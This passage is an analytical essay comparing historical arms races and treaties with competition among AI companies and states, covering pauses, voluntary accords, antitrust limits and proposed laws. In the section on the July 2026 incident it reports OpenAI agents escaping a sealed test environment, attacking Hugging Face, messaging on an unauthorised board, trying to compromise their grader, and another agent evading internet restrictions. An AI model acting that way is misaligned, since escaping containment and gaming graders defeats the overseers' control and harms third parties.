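As in repeated play, fast detection helps even quite hostile rivals keep an agreement, but as *w* approaches 1, even a tiny head start becomes too large for the agreement to hold. Verification does not itself lower *w*, but years of clean inspections might if the hostility comes mostly from fear. A reader of Girard might instead expect inspections to raise *w* by keeping each side's attention fixed on the other.

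Followers of Schmitt would ask who decides when the evidence is unclear. If a government reports that it has lost a shipment of chips, the loss could be an accident or the start of a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest chips that stop working unless they receive a licence, which would make the missing ones useless to whoever had them. This might settle the matter between governments that wanted the agreement to survive, but a government looking for a reason to leave could still cite the missing shipment. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, therefore starts with why adversaries negotiate at all and treats enforcement as a later question.

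## What past arms races and arms treaties show

Rival states have negotiated limits on their weapons for more than a century. Some agreements held for decades between governments that were preparing for war with each other. Others failed because a signatory cheated or withdrew, and some talks failed because the two sides could not agree on who should disarm first.

### How often arms races end in war

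If racing makes rivals more hostile, wars should follow arms races more often than they follow quieter periods. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tested this on 99 disputes between states. To identify races, he multiplied the two sides' rates of military buildup, so the result would be high only if both had armed quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed a race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

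*Arms Races and Escalation* (Diehl 1983), which shares its title with Wallace's article, tried to repeat Wallace's study and could not. Wallace had not published his index, and because he multiplied the two countries' growth rates, one country's build-up could count as a race. A country arming at 30 per cent a year against a rival arming at 2 per cent scores 60, while two countries each arming at 7 per cent score 49. Wallace had also split the two world wars into pairs of countries, which produced many of the wars in his data. Split this way, a war of three countries against three others can count as nine cases. After Diehl changed the coding, the link between arms races and war largely disappeared.

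Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes and found a positive link between arms races and escalation every time, even when she left out the contested pairs from the world wars. She also found that in many races that seemed to have ended peacefully, the countries fought each other within five years.

| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
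|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 82% (23 of 28) | 4% (3 of 71) |
| Diehl | 25% | About 13% |
| Sample (one of several tests) | 26% (14 of 53) | 8% (17 of 204) |

All three started from disputes, which can hide any wars that arming prevented. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 don't. Among the racers, fear of the other side's weapons keeps 80 pairs from having a dispute, and 5 of the remaining 20 go to war. Among the others, 60 pairs have a dispute and 6 of them go to war. Someone who looks only at the disputes will find that a quarter led to war after a race and only a tenth did otherwise, although the racers fought fewer wars.

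Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, identified arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that races made disputes and wars more likely rather than deterring them.

Even this does not prove that the races caused the wars. Governments that expect to fight will arm first, so the same quarrel can produce both the race and the war. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* finds that races are most likely where states compete over something important and are unsure of each other, and those conditions could lead to war without a race. Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for this by modelling the start of a dispute separately from its escalation. But a statistical model can adjust only for hostility that researchers have measured. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring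 the Arms Race-War Debate*, had already asked for studies that could distinguish a direct link from an indirect or spurious one.

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, is more reassuring. Using data on 161 countries, it finds no rise in conflict soon after military spending goes up, and a small fall ten years later. It finds this even though countries that expect war spend more, which should make spending look dangerous. The fall comes mainly from civil wars, and the paper finds no significant effect on direct conflict between two states. Higher spending also doesn't always mean an arms race, since a country can spend more without any rival responding.

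An arms race is a fairly good warning sign of war, but most disputes that follow one end without war. If the United States and China are racing because of a deeper quarrel, stopping the race might leave much of the danger in place.

### Seven attempts at limits

These studies leave out treaties, so only individual cases can show whether rules have held rivals back.

| Negotiation or treaty | What it limited | How each side could check | What became of it |
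|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane mission, 1912 | Nothing, though Britain wanted fewer German battleships | Published budgets and visible shipyards | Failed within weeks |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers of five navies | The same, with no inspections | Ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous nuclear work, worldwide | International ownership and inspectors | Never adopted |
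| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites | Launcher limits ran out in 1977; the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | Still in force, but the Soviet Union broke it |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and factory gates | The United States left in 2019 |
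| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range nuclear weapons | Satellites, inspections and exchanges of data | Expired in February 2026 |

### Battleships that anyone could count

Germany began to expand its navy in 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain could not fight it without becoming vulnerable to other navies, even if it was smaller than Britain's. Britain responded by building more ships, a clear example of what Clausewitz called reciprocal action. In 1909 the Admiralty asked for six new battleships and ministers who wanted to save money offered four, but after a public scare about secret German building the government ordered eight. Germany turned out to have far fewer ships than the alarmists had predicted.

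In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war secretary, went to Berlin to seek a way to ease the naval race. Britain wanted Germany to build warships more slowly, while Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in any continental war that Germany had not started. Britain offered only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany, because a broader promise could have left France to face Germany alone. The talks failed, and Germany went ahead with a new naval law.

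The two governments could have verified a limit on battleships, since neither could hide one for long. Their obstacle was a disagreement about who would side with whom in a war, the kind of question Schmitt thought came before any rule. But they did try to trade limits on ships for a promise of neutrality, so Schmitt would have to explain why enemies bargained at all.

The naval race then slowed without an agreement. Germany spent more of its money on its army, and early in 1913 Tirpitz said he could accept ten battleships to Britain's sixteen. This counts against the view that arms races escalate on their own, because the naval race was easing when war came in 1914 over a crisis in the Balkans. Defenders of that view can answer that the race had already pushed Britain towards France and Russia.

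After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began to race each other in building battleships. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 American ships, some of them still under construction, and asked Britain and Japan to scrap another 36 between them. The resulting treaty allowed Britain and the United States equal tonnage in battleships and Japan three-fifths as much. France and Italy accepted smaller shares. With few exceptions, the five countries agreed not to start building new battleships for ten years.

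The agreement also made Japan's smaller share safe to accept. Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific, and without them a larger American fleet would have had trouble fighting near Japan. In Jervis's terms, the treaty favoured defence over attack. American codebreakers also helped, because they were reading Japan's diplomatic cables and knew that it would settle for six ships to America's ten, although its negotiators were asking for seven.

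The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is probably the best historical case for treating a race as a coordination problem. The three leading navies were all spending money they wanted to save, and the United States, the country best able to win the race, proposed stopping it. But navies kept competing by building large cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Limiting their number took another treaty, in 1930.

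The limits collapsed when Japan came to want an empire more than it wanted the agreement. Its army seized Manchuria in 1931, and naval officers who regarded the ratio as a humiliation gained influence. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the old limit. Japan had exceeded the limits on some cruisers earlier, but that cheating did not destroy the treaty. Japan left openly, and no inspector could have prevented that. Someone who thinks arms races are irreducible rivalries can reasonably cite the 1930s, but not the 1920s, as evidence.

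### Who gives up the bomb first

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a United Nations commission, proposed placing atomic energy under international control. A new authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mining, and inspect the rest. It would punish violations, and no country could veto the punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

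The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic bombs before settling the controls. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to give up its bombs with no guarantee of inspections. Each proposal required the other side to rely on a promise that nobody could enforce, so the commitment problem fits this case better than any other. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

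Probably neither government badly wanted the deal. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Americans were in no hurry to give up their monopoly. Removing the veto also raised Schmitt's question of who would control the enforcer. The Soviet Union expected the United States and its friends to outvote it in any authority that enforced the deal.

A staged plan, in which each side gave up a little at a time, might have reduced the risk to both. But it could not have removed the American lead in knowledge, because scientists who had built one bomb could build another. Similarly, an AI company that deleted its best model but kept the researchers who trained it would still know how to build another.

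### Enemies who signed anyway

On 8 May 1972 President Nixon announced that the United States was mining the harbours of North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was supplying. Eighteen days later he and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two small sites for shooting down missiles, later reduced to one.

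Limiting missile defences left both sides vulnerable, which gave them less reason to strike first or build more missiles. A country that could shoot down most of the missiles its enemy had left after a first strike might be tempted to strike first, and its enemy would then build more missiles to be sure that some got through.

Both sides could check the agreements with satellites, and they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them. This avoided the danger that Coe and Vaynman see in letting inspectors into military sites. The two sides also did not need equal numbers of launchers. The Soviet Union kept about 2,350 and the United States about 1,700, partly because the United States had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile.

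SALT I's weakness was that it capped missile launchers but not warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union responded by putting more warheads on each missile, and both added thousands during the 1970s. They shifted their competition to what the treaty didn't limit, as naval powers had done with cruisers after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

The INF Treaty of 1987 went further by abolishing a whole class of missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Grieco's theory does not easily explain why a state would give up more than twice as many weapons as its main enemy. One answer is that the American missiles were a greater threat to the other side's territory. Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet missiles given up in return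 could not reach most of the United States. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on the military.

President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire only four years before the treaty. The treaty is therefore strong evidence against the claim that enemies cannot share rules, though a follower of Schmitt could reply that the enmity was already fading under Gorbachev. SALT I is harder to explain this way, because the Cold War lasted nearly two more decades after it. Schmitt's own history of European war suggests a better conclusion, that enemies can keep rules that don't require them to stop being enemies.

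These treaties also suggest that states can keep agreements without an enforcer. No authority stood above the two superpowers, yet the ABM Treaty lasted 30 years and the INF Treaty 31. Each side expected the other to respond in kind if it withdrew, and each had enough missiles to survive if the other cheated for a while.

But detection did not always lead to a remedy. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union did not admit this until 1989. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019, citing both the missile and the fact that the treaty had never bound China. A slow response was tolerable because neither the radar nor the missile could have won a war by itself.

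### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. If the race in germ weapons had come only from mistrust, that decision should have reassured other states.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. It set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat, and the programme as a whole came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

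Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans were secretly running one too. If his colleagues thought the same, mistrust was part of the reason for the programme, and the American decision to stop developing such weapons had not reduced that mistrust. Without inspections, the United States could not prove that it was keeping its word.

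Inspections would have been difficult, because a laboratory can use the same fermenters to make a vaccine or a weapon, and a small stock of germs is enough to grow a large one. Countries spent years negotiating a system of checks, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing commercial secrets and American research on defences against biological weapons.

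### The end of New START

New START was the last in the series of treaties that began with SALT I. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), the treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also stopped sharing the data the treaty required, although both governments said they were still observing the limits.

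So both countries apparently kept to the limits for more than five years without inspections, and without shared data for the last three. Each could still count the other's silos and bombers by satellite, and neither had much to gain from more warheads when it could already destroy the other. This restraint is hard to reconcile with Girard's prediction of endless escalation.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. Russian and American negotiators agreed talks should start soon. Six months later there was still no dialogue, according to a source in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms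 Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

In the spring, Trump raised a cap on American, Russian and Chinese warheads with Xi Jinping and claimed "a very a positive response", according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). On 19 November the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen, declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that they set no deadline or format for the dialogue. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for expecting formal talks, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

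Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis, says that Putin repeated his offer at Shenzhen and that Trump refused it. It says that China resists partly because a freeze would make its inferiority permanent. China has about 600 warheads, compared with 3,700 in the American stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian. It has also promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its small force would have to survive an attack before it could retaliate, and telling an enemy where the missiles are would make that harder.

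A third power also makes limits harder to agree on. Two countries can agree to have equal numbers of warheads, but if the United States and Russia each insisted on having as many as both its rivals combined, both could succeed only if China had none. Russia also wants British and French weapons counted. The treaty therefore lapsed even though Russia was willing to keep its limits and the United States had said it was observing them. Mearsheimer's theory explains this fairly well, since the United States was unwilling to limit itself against one rival while another was growing.

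Since it lapsed, Russia and the United States have continued several Cold War measures to prevent accidents, including warnings before missile launches, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. China voluntarily gave the United States such warnings before tests in 2024 and 2026. China is also unlikely to exceed 700 deployed missiles and bombers soon, so all three countries could promise to respect that limit without China giving up much. Countries can take small steps like these with little sacrifice and without deciding who should be ahead.

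### How AI differs from warships and missiles

Naval limits worked partly because battleships took years to build. When Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving the treaty, its rivals had time to begin new ships before Japan could finish any. A country leaving an AI agreement could immediately use its existing chips for forbidden work, so two years' notice would protect the others only if that country followed the rules until the notice period ended.

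Past arms negotiators also had something fairly stable to count. A limit on chips would be the nearest equivalent to a limit on battleships, and it would invite the same evasion as the limits of 1922 and 1972. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given task every year, then after three years a country with a fixed number of chips could do work that once would have taken eight times as many. Countries could therefore continue the race by improving their algorithms, without breaking the treaty.

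Past arms treaties usually saved money. Battleships brought in no revenue, so finance ministers were glad to see them scrapped. Advanced AI, by contrast, brings in revenue and may help cure diseases, so a government that limits it gives up some of those benefits. Once a country has deployed enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, additional ones are worth much less to it. But if more capable AI keeps bringing military advantages, neither side will reach a level at which it can comfortably stop.

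Two differences could make an agreement on AI easier. Hughes had to persuade navies to scrap ships they already owned, while a limit on future models would leave existing ones in use. Developers may also fear their own AI, whereas admirals did not fear their own battleships. That fear would help most in limiting large training projects, because these need data centres that others can find. Research on new algorithms is more like Biopreparat's work, because a few laboratories can do it under the cover of ordinary civilian research. A government that has honestly stopped such research may find it just as hard to prove.

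## Whether rules can bind competing AI companies

No authority stands above the United States and China, so a treaty between them lasts only as long as both want it to. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, both answer to the American government, which could inspect them, fine them or order them to stop training a model. Each would then have a reason to keep the rules even if it distrusted the other.

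The payoff table introduced at the start can show how much difference a penalty makes. Suppose a company that races alone gets 5 instead of 3, so that two companies face a Prisoner's Dilemma even though neither minds the other's success. Suppose also that the law fines a company that races. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

| Expected penalty | Best reply to a rival that holds back | Best reply to a rival that races | Resulting game |
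|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Race | Race | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Between 1 and 2 | Hold back | Race | Stag hunt |
| Above 2 | Hold back | Hold back | Restraint pays whatever the rival does |

If regulators catch only one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 8 to pass the higher threshold. A fine of 8 is twice what each company gets from mutual restraint.

The penalty doesn't affect a foreign company that the law doesn't cover. If such a company races while an American one obeys, the foreign company gets 5 and the American one gets 0. This gives American developers an argument against any rule that doesn't also hold back Chinese developers. To address this, Amodei proposes combining rules at home with controls on chip exports.

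Congress had passed no such law by the start of December 2026, so the evidence mostly concerns what companies did without one.

### How the rival laboratories began

Several leading companies exist partly because their founders did not trust others to build AI safely. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, in contrast to Google's for-profit laboratory, which then led the field, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman as saying in 2017 that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. It also quotes Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, as saying that the goal was for AGI to go well, whoever built it.

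Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, an early language model, before he left to found Anthropic, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) suggests that each laboratory may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. A founder who doubts a rival's caution has a reason to compete even without the imitation that a reader of Girard might see here.

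Amodei hopes to turn this competition into a "race to the top". He explains in the second part of his essay that this means making careful practices so attractive that competitors copy them, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

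Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objects that Anthropic is drawing its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

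The strategy helps if the better practices remove more risk than the lost time adds, and nobody has measured either quantity. Suppose rivals copy Anthropic's practices and this lowers the chance of a disaster from 20 to 15 per cent, but Anthropic's presence also brings superintelligence forward by a year. If another year of safety research would have lowered the chance by more than five points, the world would have been safer without the company.

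### Promises a company can rewrite

Competitors have copied Anthropic at least once. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to hold back any model that proved too dangerous until it had adequate safeguards. Other leading developers then issued similar policies, all of them voluntary, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

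Anthropic's caution soon delayed a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by almost a week. In February 2025 its safety staff warned that the model might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he postponed the release for tests. The tests showed that the model was less dangerous than the staff had feared. He later called the decision painful, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

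Anthropic also loosened the policy. In the 2023 version, it promised to define its fourth safety level before any model reached the third. When Claude Opus 4 reached the third level in May 2025, Anthropic had published only part of that definition, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that the old policy was outdated. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

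In Patell and Guest's terms, the original pledge did not tie Anthropic's hands, because the company evidently thought it could withstand the damage to its reputation. But a company that wanted to cooperate might also have changed the pledge, because in a stag hunt restraint is a poor choice when rivals race.

Anthropic took roughly that position in June 2026. Felstead reports that the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American, did not think this was a genuine call to slow down.

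### The letter, the attack and the pauses

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

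John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter because he thought it would help establish common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. Such knowledge is useful in a stag hunt, where each player has to believe that the others want restraint and that they believe he wants it too. But the letter did not commit any company to anything.

The same month, OpenAI lost control of its models while testing their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their sealed environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

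OpenAI then stopped some of its work. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks. Brockman explained in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that it had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that it did so because another agent had got round restrictions on internet access during training.

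These pauses show that a company can stop without an agreement or a law. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI would cooperate, because it had just lost control of its agents and had good reasons to stop regardless of what its competitors did. But they suggest that OpenAI's leaders now take the danger from their own models seriously, which makes it more likely that the race is a stag hunt.

### Three steps and a voluntary accord

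Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement) and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet.

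He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives outside experts lasting access like an employee's. They check the company's commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Some banks already have supervisors working alongside their staff.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law stands in the way.
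3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI followed. Six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have been embedded at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But Mowshowitz notes that the laboratories have not given evaluators access to everything an employee could see, because they want to protect their intellectual property. States face a similar trade-off between verification and secrecy in arms inspections.

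Altman thought companies could begin pacing without new laws. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he says OpenAI now makes an explicit case for safety before any round of reinforcement learning it expects to make a model much more capable.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that laboratories already had a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers would never buy a dangerous product. That may hold for harm to customers, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before customers could decide whether to buy them.

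On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce it, so the expected penalty in the table above is zero. The accord could still help companies that want to cooperate by giving them a common standard for judging each other.

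### When slowing down together may be illegal

American antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, which is roughly what Amodei wants AI companies to do. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds whatever the justification. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are the classic example.

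He applies this to a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work if its model fails a safety test, and other developers then pause work on similar models.

| Form of the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company has a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still limits what the others produce |
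| The companies sign a formal agreement | High, because a court might condemn it automatically |

Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more reliable, but they also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists. A court might not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court once rejected a claim by an engineers' association that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

Some officials think companies are exaggerating the antitrust risk. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division in September, invited the laboratories to bring him their concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the division, said the law did not prohibit legitimate safety work. Since 2014, official policy has also reassured companies that they can share technical information about cyber threats. But sharing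 that information doesn't restrict how fast a company develops AI, so the policy offers little protection to a pact to limit speed.

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Even an unlikely lawsuit can deter a company, because a court can triple the damages. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that one lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow progress.

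There is also good reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors. Carmakers that worked together on cleaner technology agreed not to do better than the law required, and European regulators fined them about a billion dollars. AI companies that shared a safety standard might likewise agree never to exceed it.

Antitrust law is a much greater obstacle to private agreements between AI companies than to rules made by Congress. A statute would largely remove the problem, because companies that obey it are not conspiring.

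### A law or an agreement between laboratories

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for such a law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out:

1. Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test and audit models, and the authorities can block those that pose unacceptable risks.
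3. Every developer has to accept embedded evaluators, as Amodei had proposed in September.
4. A company waits about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and a regulator can extend the wait.
5. Models that reach a given level of capability have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities can stop their training or release.

Federal law would set a minimum, and individual states could mostly go further. Companies would remain liable for harm that they caused through carelessness.

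The waiting period is the newest of these ideas. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep AI from improving itself faster and faster while people studied each new model. Its effect would grow as development sped up. If work on a successor could not begin until the wait was over, a 60-day wait would slow progress by 38 per cent if the successor took 100 days to build, and by 86 per cent if it took ten.

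Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it may still use a new model for safety work. That is a modest sacrifice. If each model helped build the next, the wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year, compared with up to four under a 90-day wait.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman made a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence can surpass people, with the limits rising as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing.

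Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI increasingly has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. They say the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". They are describing the position of a player in a stag hunt, who does best if everyone cooperates but loses by cooperating alone.

They suggest measuring capability by perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of a text) alongside other tests. OpenAI has begun publishing its own figures, but outsiders can't check them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture some improvements in reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

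The two plans differ mainly in who decides. Amodei would let public authorities stop a model. Altman and Brockman rely on shared standards and don't say who would check compliance or punish violations. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already raised the possibility of an agreed annual limit on the growth of AI capability, and the race continued.

### Who would gain from the rules

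Many people suspect the companies of wanting rules that protect them from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that requests for regulation and an antitrust exemption together set off "all of my alarm bells". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety as a pretext for a cartel. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to large companies writing the rules for everyone.

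Some details of the proposals count against this charge. A framework that Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that had trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. To be covered, a developer would also need AI revenue of over $500 million or annual research spending of over $1 billion, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Most start-ups would be exempt. The waiting period would also hurt the leader most, because its rivals could use the time to catch up.

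Other details support the charge. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company earning $50 billion, but about 10 per cent at a company just above the $500 million threshold. Large companies can also afford more lobbyists to influence how regulators apply the rules. Mowshowitz worries that a developer could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without becoming much safer. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate policy.

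Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, complains that Amodei discusses how to control AI but not how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it. This is close to Schmitt's question about who controls the enforcer. But companies can challenge a regulator in court, and voters can replace the government that appointed it, while states lack these checks on an enforcer.

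Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A law may be more likely once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though President Trump could veto it.

### Which acts cost enough to count

Altman's and Amodei's statements, the employees' letter and the White House accord required little sacrifice from their supporters, so they are weak evidence of willingness to cooperate. A delay can be stronger evidence. Suppose any company that postpones a model loses 3 points by falling behind its rivals. A company that cares about safety gains back 2 points because its model will be safer, while one that cares only about winning gains back none. Both also gain *r* points in reputation. The careful company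 delays if *r* is above 1 and the other only if *r* is above 3, so when *r* is between 1 and 3, a delay shows that a company cares about safety.

Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if the company's safeguards still aren't good enough. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more, according to Mynavi News. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, and recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

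Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month gap. But smaller research projects continued, so the next model may be less than six weeks late. Anthropic had also released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November.

The delay probably also improved Anthropic's reputation. The company had just sold shares to the public and was asking Congress for a law. Its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors did not expect the delay to cost Anthropic much.

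Even so, this is the best evidence so far that a leading company will voluntarily weaken its competitive position. Anthropic's policy in February was that it would not pause unless it had a significant lead, yet in November it delayed its next model while competitors kept working. OpenAI probably lost more training in its September pause, but that pause followed an incident, so a company that cared only about winning might have paused too.

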